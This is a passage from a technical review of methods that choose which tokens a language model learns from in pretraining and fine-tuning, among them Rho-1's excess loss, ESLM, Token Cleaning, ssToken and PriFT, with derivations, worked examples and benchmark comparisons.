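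Fan and Jaggi (2023), in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining*, showed that ranking can favor some kinds of text. They scored passages by how much a small model's loss on them fell between an early and a late copy of that model, then trained a 124-million-parameter model on the highest-scoring passages first. When they ranked passages separately within each of seven sources, loss on held-out text improved for all seven. When they ranked all the passages together, most of the top ones came from Wikipedia and two general web collections, and the model improved on four sources but got worse on ArXiv papers, GitHub code and StackExchange answers. Their score compares two copies of one small model and applies to whole passages, so the result may not carry over fully to tokens. But selective language modeling also ranks everything in a batch together, and a batch can mix web pages,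 code and mathematics.

Material that is rare in the curated text may get a low excess loss even if the model could learn it. Mindermann and colleagues altered an image dataset so that a fifth of the classes supplied 80% of the examples. Their method picked somewhat fewer examples from the rare classes than random sampling did, because the reference model had seen few of them and had a high loss on them. They presented this as an advantage, since rare classes matter less to the average score, but also warned that the method might neglect data about minority groups. The document filters in the previous section neglected text in African American English in this way, and a token score could too if the curated text is mostly in standard English.

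The trained model can also learn the reference model's stylistic habits. *ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference model that has already gone through reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards correct answers. On ordinary training text, its advantage over the base model was concentrated in a small number of tokens, often connecting words such as "Therefore" and "So", verbs such as "follow", or "boxed", part of the command that puts a frame around a final answer. Huang and colleagues regard these tokens as pivotal to reasoning. That is plausible for "Therefore", because a model that predicts it has to recognize that a conclusion is coming, but "boxed" looks more like a convention for presenting answers. Both get a high excess loss, and the score alone does not distinguish the two cases. Qin and colleagues similarly object that common tokens with little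 meaning can score about the same as tokens that matter to the task.

A larger reference model may help. *When Less is More* (2023) removed whole documents from a pretraining corpus according to their perplexity under reference models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters. Models trained on documents picked by the largest reference model had a perplexity 2.2% better than the best model trained on documents picked by the smallest. With images, by contrast, Mindermann and colleagues found that a tiny reference network was good enough. Predicting web text takes far more knowledge than sorting photos into ten classes, so a small reference model is missing more of what it needs. Training or running a large one takes more compute, which is one reason Qin and colleagues, and Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, use no separate reference model.

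### A fixed share of every batch

Selection keeps a fixed share of tokens, however many are useful. Lin and colleagues found that only 26% of tokens had a falling loss, yet they kept 60% in training. If the training text resembles the held-out sample, more than half of the selected tokens must come from the other groups. They chose the share by training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens at several settings, and accuracy on maths problems was best at around 60%. The best share could well be different for a cleaner or messier corpus.

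In the five-token example, keeping 60% means keeping three tokens. The third, after "hypotenuse" and "squared", is "xq7", which has an excess loss of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for "of". Training then gives a random username the same weight as the two useful words because of a difference of 0.1, which is probably smaller than the error in either loss. Such close decisions become more common as the model catches up with the reference model, because excess losses shrink toward zero while the top 60% still get full weight and the rest get none.

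Moore and Lewis kept every sentence whose score passed a cutoff, rather than a fixed share of sentences, and chose the cutoff that gave the lowest perplexity on held-out speeches. A single cutoff worked because neither of their scoring models changed. In selective language modeling, the scores depend on the losses of the model being trained, which fall as training proceeds, so a cutoff that suits the start of training may select almost nothing near the end.

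Huang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice with a gradual weight. They subtract the average excess loss of the sequence, $\mu$, from each token's excess loss, then convert the result into a weight close to 1:

$$w_i = \text{clip}\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-(\Delta_i-\mu)}},\; 1-\epsilon,\; 1+\epsilon\right)$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 2 and equals 1 for a token with average excess loss. The clip function keeps the weight within $\epsilon$ of 1. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.6. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.5 for illustration, the weights are 0.76 for "of", 1.5 for "hypotenuse", 0.80 for "xq7", 1.42 for "squared" and 0.5 for "Kudos". "Of" and "xq7" have similar scores and now get similar weights, and no token gets a weight of zero.

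Subtracting each sequence's average leaves both a page of gibberish and a page of excellent mathematics with an average weight near 1, because each token is compared only with others in its sequence. Ranking tokens across a batch can shift training from the gibberish to the mathematics, but it can also shift training from one subject to another, as in Fan and Jaggi's experiment.

### Easy to predict and worth learning

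A reference model may predict a token well simply because the token is routine. In *When Less is More*, keeping the documents with the lowest perplexity produced worse models than keeping those in the middle of the range, and the difference grew with the size of the reference model. Very predictable text tends to be repetitive. Excess loss avoids much of this problem because text that is easy for both models scores near zero. However, a phrase that only the reference model has memorized, such as a copyright notice repeated throughout the curated text, scores high until the model in training learns it, which probably does not take long.

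The reverse mistake, discarding a learnable fact because the reference model has not seen it, may matter more. Suppose a web page gives the year in which a small bridge opened. If the curated text never mentions the bridge, neither the reference model nor the model in training can guess the year. Both losses are high, so the excess loss is near zero and the method drops the year along with the random usernames, even though a language model could learn it from that page.

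Masking the year is correct under the derivation, because learning a fact that has no bearing on the held-out data cannot lower the loss there. This suits training a model to solve maths problems, where the same methods recur on many pages, but it is riskier for training a model with broad knowledge, since many facts appear on only a few pages. The masked year remains in the context, though, so the model may still learn some of the fact if the page later says how old the bridge is.

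## What training on selected tokens gained in pretraining

Lin and colleagues ran the main experiments on selective language modeling in 2024, mostly on mathematics. Their selectively trained models solved far more problems than copies trained on the same text with every token counted in the loss. Later experiments without curated text produced small gains or none.

### Gains on maths problems

The maths web pages came from OpenWebMath, a collection of about 14 billion tokens. Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama and Mistral on slightly more than one pass through it, keeping 60% of tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral. They tested the models on nine sets of maths and science problems, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

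| Average accuracy on nine benchmarks (%) | TinyLlama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Before continued pretraining | 13.4 | 52.0 |
| After ordinary training on OpenWebMath | 21.6 | 55.8 |
| After selective training on OpenWebMath | 38.1 | 66.2 |
| Gain of selective over ordinary training | 16.5 | 10.4 |

The gains were largest on word problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, TinyLlama scored 29.8% after selective training, compared with 6.4% after ordinary training, and Mistral scored 66.9%, compared with 42.9%. The gains on multiple-choice science and maths questions were only about two points. Mistral gained 18.8 points on SAT questions, but that set has only 32 questions, so the gain amounts to six more correct answers.

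Selective training also matched the accuracy of ordinary training with up to ten times fewer tokens. Further passes through OpenWebMath produced smaller gains. When Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama on 30 billion selected tokens instead of 9 billion, its average accuracy rose from 38.1% to 40.9%.

They also compared their Mistral model with DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of maths text. DeepSeekMath averaged 68.4%, only about two points more than Mistral did after 15 billion. However, that count excludes Mistral's original pretraining, which had already brought it to 52%.

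In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and maths in a ratio of 6:3:1. They trained the reference model on 1.9 billion tokens from open datasets such as Tulu-v2 and OpenHermes-2.5, which consist of instructions and answers for AI assistants. Compared with ordinary training, selective training improved results on 15 benchmarks by an average of 6.8%, with gains above 10% in code and maths. TinyLlama had already trained on most of this text, so ordinary training on it again probably improved the model little.

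### How much came from the curated text

The ordinary and selectively trained models did not train directly on the curated maths text, but that text influenced which web tokens counted in selective training. The gain could therefore come partly from the curated text and partly from leaving out noisy tokens.

Lin and colleagues tested selection without curated text by training the reference model on OpenWebMath itself, the same text they were selecting from. They did not use excess loss for these runs. One score was the reference model's loss alone, and training dropped the tokens with the highest loss. In the earlier five-token example, keeping three tokens by this rule would keep "of", "squared" and "hypotenuse" and drop "Kudos" and the random username. The other score was entropy, which measures how uncertain the reference model is before it reads the next token:

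$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x_{<i})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, and high when it spreads the probability over many. Training dropped the tokens at the positions with the highest entropy.

| Share of tokens kept | Accuracy (%), selected by reference loss | Accuracy (%), selected by entropy |
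|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary training) | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 90% | 23.4 | 23.2 |
| 80% | 23.4 | 23.3 |
| 70% | 23.9 | 23.0 |
| 60% | 23.0 | 23.4 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 19.8 |

These are TinyLlama's averages on six of the maths benchmarks. Keeping between 60% and 90% of tokens made little difference, and keeping half was worse than ordinary training. The best result, 24.8%, came from keeping only tokens in the best 70% by both scores, about 60% of the total. This gain of 3.3 points probably overstates the true gain a little, because it is the best of 21 settings compared on the same benchmarks. Using the same reference model to select from a larger maths collection of 55 billion tokens gave a gain of 1.8 points.

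On the same six benchmarks, selective training with the curated reference model raised TinyLlama from 21.5% to 44.1%, a gain of 22.6 points. The largest gain without curated text was about a seventh of that. Much of the 22.6-point gain therefore probably came from the curated text, through the choice of tokens. The evidence is indirect, because Lin and colleagues changed the score used to choose tokens as well as the reference model's training text. A direct test would train the ordinary model on the same half billion curated tokens alongside the web text.

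Two other results fit this explanation. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models trained with and without selective training on 69,000 worked solutions that use a programming tool, then tested them on seven benchmarks. The advantage from selective training was 6.2 points for TinyLlama and 2.7 for Mistral, down from 16.5 and 10.4 before fine-tuning. The two comparisons differ in their benchmarks and use of tools, but the advantage would also shrink if selective training had partly taught the models to write out solutions, which the fine-tuning then taught to both kinds of model.

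The loss on MetaMath, a set of maths problems, also fell much more during selective training than during ordinary training. Lin and colleagues present this as evidence that selected tokens matter more for later tasks. But they name MetaMath's creators as a source of the reference model's synthetic training text, so the test partly measures how closely the trained model came to resemble that text.

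The smaller gain without curated text may come from removing noise, as Lin and colleagues suggest, but selecting by loss catches only some kinds of noise. Yuan and colleagues replaced some words with wrong ones and measured the loss of a GPT-2 model trained on clean text. The average loss was 4.0 on the original words, 17.4 on random replacements and 6.6 on plausible ones. A score based on loss would easily identify the random words, but it would not separate many of the plausible ones from ordinary difficult text.

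### What selection costs

Lin and colleagues say token selection adds no computation during pretraining. That is nearly true of the training run itself, because ranking the tokens in a batch takes very little time. The extra computation comes from the reference model.

Masking saves almost no compute to offset it. Masked tokens still go through the forward pass, which computes the predictions, because they serve as context. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, must also go through their positions, because the loss on a later token depends on what the model computed at earlier ones.

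We can estimate the extra computation in the maths experiment by assuming that a backward pass takes about twice as much as a forward pass. The unit is a TinyLlama forward pass over a billion tokens.

| Step | Tokens processed | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15 billion | 45 |
| Training the reference model (three passes over 0.5 billion tokens) | 1.5 billion | 4.5 |
| Scoring the corpus with the reference model | 14 billion | 14 |
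| Selective training in total | | 63.5 |

By this estimate, selective training takes about 40% more computation than ordinary training on the same text, although it includes 40% fewer tokens in the loss. The gain on maths problems was easily worth the extra computation. Ordinary training of TinyLlama took about three and a half hours on 32 H100 GPUs, so this would have added an hour or two. Developers who keep the scores can reuse them in later runs on the same corpus.

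The overhead would be harder to justify for a gain of two or three points. Scoring takes less compute with a smaller reference model, so Lin and colleagues used TinyLlama to select tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Llama 2's average rose only from 43.5% to 44.4%. One likely reason is that the two models no longer start from the same parameters. The excess loss then reflects both what the reference model learned from the curated text and all the other differences between TinyLlama and Llama 2, including the many things that Llama 2 already predicts better.

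### ESLM, selection without a reference model

Bal and colleagues avoid these costs by scoring text with the model that is being trained. Their method, ESLM, also drops whole sequences before the expensive part of the computation. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, and run them through only the first one to three layers of the model.
2. Compute the loss or the entropy of each token from this partial pass, and average it over each sequence.
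3. Drop the sequences with the lowest averages, typically the bottom 10%.
4. Run the full model on the remaining sequences and score each token again by loss or entropy.
5. Drop the lowest-scoring tokens from the loss, again typically 10%, and train on the average loss of the rest.

With both shares at 10%, about 81% of the original tokens count toward the loss. Bal and colleagues set the cutoffs by value at risk, a measure from finance, which here is the score that a chosen share of tokens falls below. The average loss of the tokens above the cutoff is called conditional value at risk, and no other group of the same size has a higher average loss. Training to lower this average therefore focuses on the tokens the model currently predicts worst. Bal and colleagues present this as an interpretation of the method and do not claim that it guarantees robustness.

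Unlike the runs without curated text, which dropped the tokens that were hardest for the reference model, ESLM drops the easiest tokens and keeps all the hard ones, including those that nobody could predict. In the five-token example, dropping the token with the lowest loss removes "of" and keeps the random username "xq7", which then supplies almost half of the remaining loss. Mindermann and colleagues' image experiment, where training on the highest-loss tenth of examples failed badly, shows the danger of dropping too many easy examples. ESLM avoids most of this danger by dropping only a small share of tokens.

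The loss-based score tends to keep technical terms such as "alkanes", while the entropy-based score also keeps many common words and punctuation marks where it is unclear how the sentence will continue.

### ESLM's results and the test of selective language modeling

Bal and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on a corpus of 6 billion tokens from seven sources, including web pages, books and code. They measured how many arithmetic operations each method needed to reach a fixed loss on held-out text. ESLM needed up to 22.5% fewer operations than ordinary training, with the largest reduction at 350 million parameters.

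They also compared ESLM with selective language modeling, but without curated text. The reference model was an ordinary GPT-2 of the same size, taken from the end of training on the same corpus. The comparison is therefore a useful check on the transfer explanation, though it doesn't replicate the maths experiments. The table gives the results for the 124-million-parameter model.

| Method | Operations needed, relative to ordinary training |
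|---|---|
| Random token selection | +298% |
| Selective language modeling, ordinary reference model | +12% |
| Dropping the lowest 10% of tokens by a fixed score | −2% |
| ESLM, token selection only | −2% |
| ESLM, sequence selection only | −15% |
| ESLM, both steps | −16% |

Dropping whole sequences produced nearly all of ESLM's compute saving, because a dropped sequence skips the full model. Bal and colleagues conclude that token selection adds a complementary benefit, but here it reduced compute by only one more percentage point. The result for random selection is hard to interpret, because dropping a modest share of tokens at random should not quadruple the compute. That baseline may have dropped far more text than ESLM did.

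A version that adjusts the share of tokens it drops during training saved about as much, 16.5%. It drops fewer tokens when the loss on the hardest ones rises and more when it falls, and the share settled between 10% and 20%. The saving was smaller, between 5% and 6%, when Bal and colleagues replaced 5% or 10% of the prediction targets with random tokens. ESLM keeps most of these random tokens because their losses are high.

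Bal and colleagues also tested the models on nine general benchmarks after giving each method about the same amount of computation. The table shows the average accuracy in percent. "Equal" means that the seven sources had equal shares of the corpus, and "weighted" means that web pages and Wikipedia had larger shares.

| Model size and corpus | Ordinary | Selective, ordinary reference | ESLM, loss | ESLM, entropy |
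|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, equal | 38.5 | 38.5 | 39.4 | 39.0 |
| 124 million, weighted | 39.6 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 39.6 |
| 350 million, equal | 42.8 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| 350 million, weighted | 44.1 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| 774 million, equal | 43.8 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.8 |
| 774 million, weighted | 43.9 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 44.7 |

Selective language modeling with an ordinary reference model always scored within 0.6 points of ordinary training, and it scored lower in three of the six comparisons. ESLM was ahead of ordinary training more often, by up to 0.8 points. The standard errors for the smallest model imply an uncertainty of about 0.6 points in each average, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Bal and colleagues report each model's best score on each benchmark during training, which makes small differences even less reliable.

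ESLM reduced the estimated arithmetic but not the training time. The 124-million-parameter model reached the target loss in 5.3 hours with ordinary training, 9.9 hours with the loss version of ESLM, 11.7 hours with the entropy version and 17.9 hours with selective language modeling. Bal and colleagues explain that skipping scattered tokens and sequences disrupts the dense, regular computation that graphics processors are built for. But their processors were busy 96% of the time in ordinary training and 91% to 93% with ESLM, a difference too small to explain why the ESLM runs took about twice as long. Some of the estimated savings may not be real, since a graphics processor often computes a masked value and then discards it. Part of the extra time for selective language modeling came from running the reference model during training, which scoring the corpus beforehand would avoid.

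### Scale and use in released models

Lin and colleagues tested their method only with models of up to 7 billion parameters and fewer than 100 billion training tokens. They note that selection may help less when a very large model is trained on a huge corpus, because the model may learn to focus on useful patterns without it. The ESLM experiments were smaller still, so neither project shows how token selection would affect a frontier model.

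*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) independently tested excess-loss selection in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 29.8 overall when trained on the selected tokens, compared with 28.7 when trained on every token. The model trained on selected tokens kept more of its general ability, but its accuracy on maths problems, the target of the training, was two points lower.

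Lin and colleagues released their maths models, Rho-Math-1B and Rho-Math-7B, in April 2024. Apertus, another released family of models, was also pretrained with some token losses masked, but to keep the models from memorizing copyrighted text word for word. *Apertus* (2025) describes the method, a form of the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss. The developers compute the mask while loading the data, so they need no reference model or score of how useful each token is.

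This kind of masking seems to do little harm to a model's abilities. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), models trained from scratch with 2% of tokens masked did about as well on general benchmarks as models trained on every token, and sometimes better. After 128 exposures to the same book passages, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model reproduced most of them almost exactly, with an overlap score above 0.95 out of 1, while models trained with the Goldfish loss scored below 0.4.

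## Choosing which tokens to learn from in fine-tuning

A pretrained model can already predict much of a typical fine-tuning answer, so it has little left to learn from many of the answer's tokens. Researchers have therefore adapted token selection to fine-tuning, where the text is shorter and cleaner than web pages. Token selection has improved scores on general benchmarks by a few points at most, and on some models it has done worse than training on every token.

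### Why answer tokens differ in value

Comparing a fine-tuned assistant with its base model is one way to find the tokens that fine-tuning affects. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) measured how highly the base model ranked the assistant's top choice at each position in the assistant's answers to questions. The paper called a position unshifted if the two models had the same top choice, marginal if the base model ranked the assistant's choice second or third, and shifted if it ranked that choice lower. Only a small set of positions were shifted. *Nudging* (2024) made similar comparisons on models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that base models differed from their assistants more often where the base models were uncertain.

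A shifted position is not necessarily valuable. *The Imitation Game* (2026) counted shifted tokens on reasoning and maths problems, and much of the shift after supervised fine-tuning seemed to concern what to say and how to present it, not only how to reason.

### How Token Cleaning picks tokens

Pang and colleagues treat the choice of tokens as a problem of wrong labels. Standard fine-tuning labels every answer token 1, meaning worth learning, but some of them deserve a 0. Token Cleaning, their method, tries to correct these labels with a score from two models:

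$$\text{Score}(x_i) = \ell_i^{\text{base}} - \ell_i^{\text{ref}}$$

Token Cleaning compares the base model, which is the model before fine-tuning, with a reference model, which is a better version of it. Pang and colleagues call the difference in a token's loss between the two models an influence score, because it measures how the update from one to the other changed that loss. If a token is already known to be good, a large fall in its loss suggests that the update was good. Token Cleaning instead relies on the reference model being better, so it takes a large fall as a sign that the token is good and that the base model has yet to learn it. Its labels therefore depend on the quality of the reference model.

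The score is the same as excess loss except that the first loss comes from the frozen base model, not the model in training. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a similar difference between two models to find tokens that make a model less safe.

Token Cleaning then ranks all answer tokens in the dataset together and keeps the top share, usually 60%. This global ranking can drop an answer entirely, whereas local ranking keeps the top 60% of each answer. For example, if a dataset has two ten-token answers, one excellent and one useless, local ranking keeps six tokens from each, while global ranking could keep all ten from the excellent answer and two from the useless one.

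In the fixed version of Token Cleaning, one reference model scores the whole dataset, and the base model then trains on the selected tokens. The self-evolving version updates the reference model as it goes:

1. Split the examples into five equal parts.
2. Fine-tune the base model on all the answer tokens of the first part. The result is the first reference model.
3. Score the tokens of the next part with the base model and the latest reference model, and keep the top 60%.
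4. Fine-tune the reference model on those tokens to get the next reference model.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the remaining parts. The last reference model is the finished product.

Pang and colleagues write that the base model in step 3 stays the same throughout, but their pseudocode compares each reference model with the one before it.

### When cleaning should win

Pang and colleagues also give a theorem on when training on fewer, cleaner tokens should beat training on all of them. Let $\eta$ be the noise rate, the share of tokens with a wrong label. If every token is labeled 1, $\eta$ is just the share of uninformative tokens. Let $M$ be the number of tokens. The theorem limits the error of the trained model, meaning the share of informative next tokens that it guesses wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

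$$\text{error} \le \eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{M}}$$

The first term is for data quality, since each wrong label can cost at most one error. The second is for data quantity, since a small sample may by chance be unlike the text the model will meet later. Cleaning should lower the first term, but it raises the second because training then uses only a share $r$ of the tokens. The limit for cleaned tokens is the lower of the two when

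$$\eta_{\text{all}} - \eta_{\text{clean}} \ge \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{M}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{r}} - 1\right)$$

With 10 million tokens, 60% of them kept, and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.00094 and the bracket about 0.29, so the noise rate has to fall by only 0.00027, or about 0.03 percentage points. Each of the two limits holds with 95% probability, and both hold with at least 90% probability.

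This condition is easier to judge in terms of the dropped tokens. Dropping an uninformative token corrects a label, and dropping an informative one creates a wrong label. If a share $p$ of the dropped tokens is uninformative, dropping 40% of all tokens lowers the noise rate by $0.4(2p-1)$. For a fall of 0.03 points, $p$ must be about 50.03%. In effect, the theorem favors cleaning whenever slightly more than half of the dropped tokens are uninformative. Pang and colleagues could not check this on their data, because nobody knows the correct labels.

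### What the theorem leaves out

The proof assumes that tokens are independent samples, but each token in an answer depends on those before it, so 10 million tokens provide less evidence than 10 million independent draws would. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) derives a limit for text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The limit is looser for text with a longer mixing time, which is roughly the number of tokens it takes for the influence of earlier text to fade.

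*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) takes an older approach that avoids the problem by counting each whole document as one sample. Pang and colleagues' dataset has 50,000 examples. If each counted as one sample, the noise rate would have to fall by about 0.39 percentage points instead of 0.03, which is still small, and 50.5% of the dropped tokens would have to be uninformative.

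A more serious gap is that the theorem has no term for the size of the model. Its second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a model chosen before anyone looks at the data, but training fits the model to the data. A large enough model could memorize all 10 million tokens and still do badly on new text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) prove a token-level bound that does not require tokens to be independent and that includes the number of bits needed to describe the model. Their bound covers only contexts that occurred in training, with a new next token drawn for each.

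If a similar term is added to the condition for Token Cleaning, and the changes made by fine-tuning take one megabyte to describe, the noise rate has to fall by roughly 15 percentage points and about 69% of the dropped tokens have to be uninformative. Limits of this kind usually overstate the error, so the real requirement is probably lower, but 0.03 points is far too optimistic.

The theorem also treats masking an informative token as equally harmful to keeping an uninformative one. By that count, if 30% of tokens are uninformative, keeping a random 60% of all tokens raises the noise rate from 30% to 46%. But in the experiments, random selection lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score by less than half a point on average. Masking an informative token seems to do little harm, perhaps because the model can learn the same thing from other tokens.

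### What Token Cleaning gained

Pang and colleagues drew their 50,000 examples from five public datasets, after a language model had rated the examples for quality. The answers contain about 16 million tokens, nearly 90% of them from WizardLM, a set of answers written by ChatGPT. The first reference model trained on 10,000 of the best examples. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks.

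| Training | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.19 | 50.37 | 52.88 |
| All tokens of 10,000 examples | 48.79 | 55.10 | 53.85 |
| All tokens | 49.87 | 56.70 | 54.12 |
| Random 60% of tokens | 49.43 | 56.57 | 53.64 |
| Rho-1's method | 51.46 | 58.55 | 53.60 |
| Token Cleaning, fixed | 51.98 | 58.90 | 55.20 |
| Token Cleaning, self-evolving | 53.00 | 59.20 | 55.00 |

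On the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, self-evolving cleaning scored about three points higher than training on all tokens. Two thirds of that gain came from two of the seven benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and TyDiQA, which tests reading comprehension in several languages. On Mistral, self-evolving cleaning gained about one point and the fixed version did slightly better, while Rho-1's method did worse than training on all tokens.

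The "Rho-1" row may not be a fair test of the original method. Pang and colleagues describe Rho-1 as ranking tokens within each sample, but Lin and colleagues describe ranking them across a batch of about a million tokens, which is much closer to global than to local ranking. The confusion may come from Lin and colleagues' loss formula, which defines $N$ as the length of one sequence.

Pang and colleagues credit global ranking for their fixed version's advantage over Rho-1's method, but the two were nearly tied on the 3-billion-parameter model when they varied the share of tokens kept. Global ranking was ahead by 0.5 points at 60%, the setting in the main comparison. At the other settings it was ahead by 0.2 points or less, except at 50%, where it was behind by 0.2. Global ranking may matter more for a dataset with more bad answers, since these examples had already passed a quality filter.

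### Better references and more rounds

A reference model that scores higher on benchmarks does not necessarily select better tokens. Pang and colleagues replaced their 3-billion-parameter reference model with the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects (68.2 vs. 56.9), and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (84.0 vs. 74.8). But the final model trained on the tokens Llama selected scored 57.0 on MMLU and 76.4 on BoolQ, slightly below the 57.1 and 77.5 achieved with the original reference model. The final model trained on Llama's selection averaged 49.0 over all seven benchmarks, below the 49.87 from training on every token.

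Pang and colleagues suggest that the assistant, though better overall, may not be better on text like the fine-tuning data. It scored 21.6 on TyDiQA, compared with 41.2 for the original reference model, and most of the drop in the final average came from that benchmark. The mismatch between the two models used to score tokens may also have hurt, as it probably did when Lin and colleagues used TinyLlama to select tokens for Llama 2.

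More rounds of self-evolving cleaning raised some benchmark scores and lowered others. Over four rounds, the 3-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score rose from 45.5 to 51.1, while its MMLU score fell from 57.3 to 56.2, slightly below its score before fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score also fell slightly. Mistral's MMLU score stayed flat, but its BoolQ score fell from 84.0 to 81.3.

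Pang and colleagues compare this to the Matthew effect, the tendency of the rich to get richer. If the first reference model is good at a task, it labels tokens for that task well, and the next model improves further. If it is poor at a task, it picks bad tokens, and the next model may get worse. The fall on MMLU fits this account, but it was small, and the experiments did not measure label quality for each task.

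### ssToken: the model's own past as a reference

ssToken, from Qin and colleagues, avoids training a separate reference model by comparing the model in training with an earlier copy of itself, the history model. This can be the base model or a running average of saved copies. The score is

$$\text{REL}(x_i) = \ell_i^{\text{history}} - \ell_i^{\text{current}}$$

where REL stands for retrospective excess loss. The current model now takes the place of the better model, so a high score means that it has already improved on that token. Qin and colleagues reason that such a token must be learnable, unlike noise, and that the model had not mastered it beforehand.

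At the start of training the two models are identical, so every token scores zero and selection by this score is nearly random. These first choices could affect later ones, because the model improves most on the kinds of tokens it has already trained on.

Qin and colleagues add a second score, which does not depend on loss and works from the first step, when REL is useless. For each answer token, it measures how much of the model's attention goes to the prompt rather than to the earlier part of the answer. They add up the attention weights on prompt tokens in one of the model's later layers and average over that layer's attention heads, which gives a score between 0 and 1. An answer token that depends heavily on the prompt is more likely to be following the instruction.

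The final score is the average of the attention score and REL, with REL first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each answer. A token with a rescaled REL of 0.2 and an attention score of 0.7 gets 0.45, so it ranks above one with 0.6 and 0.1, which gets 0.35. Training keeps the top 60% of tokens in each answer, or 80% for the largest model tested, so each token is ranked only against others in the same answer.

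| Average over ten benchmarks | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Qwen 2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 50.35 | 57.49 | 59.73 | 64.50 |
| Random selection | 49.82 | 57.42 | 58.72 | 64.62 |
| Rho-1's method | 51.65 | 59.01 | 58.49 | 64.80 |
| Token Cleaning (better version) | 51.87 | 59.14 | 58.83 | 64.87 |
| ssToken | 52.50 | 59.44 | 60.48 | 65.84 |

ssToken had the highest average on all four models. On Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Rho-1's method and Token Cleaning both did worse than training on every token, and Rho-1's method did worse than random selection. ssToken's gain there was 0.75 points, about four fifths of it from TyDiQA alone. Token selection did little for knowledge tests such as MMLU on any of the models, which Qin and colleagues attribute to how much those tests depend on pretraining.

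### PriFT: weights from the frozen pretrained model

PriFT takes its weights from the model as it was before fine-tuning, which stays frozen. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, argue that a token the pretrained model finds very unlikely can be costly to learn. Forcing the model to produce it may require large changes that damage what the model already knows. In the simpler version, PriFT-prob, each token's weight is the probability that the pretrained model gave it:

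$$w_i = p_{\text{pre}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

PriFT-prob ranks tokens very differently from excess loss. If we treat the model in training from the earlier maths forum example as the pretrained model, its losses of 0.2 on "of" and 3.0 on "hypotenuse" would give PriFT-prob weights of 0.82 and 0.05, although "hypotenuse" had the highest excess loss. Both methods nearly ignore the random username.

The practical difference is smaller than the difference in weights. The gradient that raises a token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so a nearly certain token has almost no effect on training whatever its weight. At the start of training, PriFT-prob's weight is $p$, which makes the weighted gradient $p(1-p)$. This is about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01, 0.25 at probability 0.5 and 0.05 at probability 0.95. PriFT-prob therefore trains most strongly on tokens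 with probabilities near 0.5.

Probability weighting can still suppress technical words that matter to the task. PriFT-mass, the second version, adds up the pretrained probabilities of the actual token and every token that is no more likely, and keeps the token if the sum is at least 0.5. Suppose the pretrained model gives "therefore" a probability of 0.4, "so" 0.3, "thus" 0.2, and all other words 0.1 combined. If the text continues with "so", the sum is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and PriFT-mass keeps the token with full weight. If it continues with "thus", the sum is 0.3, and PriFT-mass masks the token. It always keeps the pretrained model's top choice, even if that token's probability is low.

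### Why the weights should not move

An earlier method, DFT, also weights each token by its probability, but takes the probability from the model in training. Wang and colleagues found that these weights drift quickly. They fine-tuned a model on 10,000 medical questions with DFT and compared its probabilities on held-out answers with those of the pretrained model. The correlation soon fell to about 0.8. The probabilities of tokens that started out likely moved toward 1, and those of the least likely fifth moved toward 0. A likely token gets a larger weight, so the model learns it better, which raises its weight again. ssToken may have a similar problem, since it also uses the model in training to select tokens, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

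Freezing a model isn't enough to prevent this. When Wang and colleagues used a frozen copy that had already trained on 2,000 examples with DFT, results were substantially worse than with the untouched pretrained model. Token Cleaning, however, needs a fine-tuned reference model. The two findings do not conflict, because Token Cleaning measures what fine-tuning changed, while PriFT measures how plausible tokens were under the model before fine-tuning.

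Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100,000 worked solutions to maths problems and had each model answer every test question 16 times. The table gives averages over five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Questions solved at least once in 16 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.95 | 64.12 |
| All tokens, equal weight | 23.54 | 55.52 |
| DFT | 35.89 | 53.86 |
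| PriFT-prob | 39.65 | 68.62 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.67 | 69.60 |

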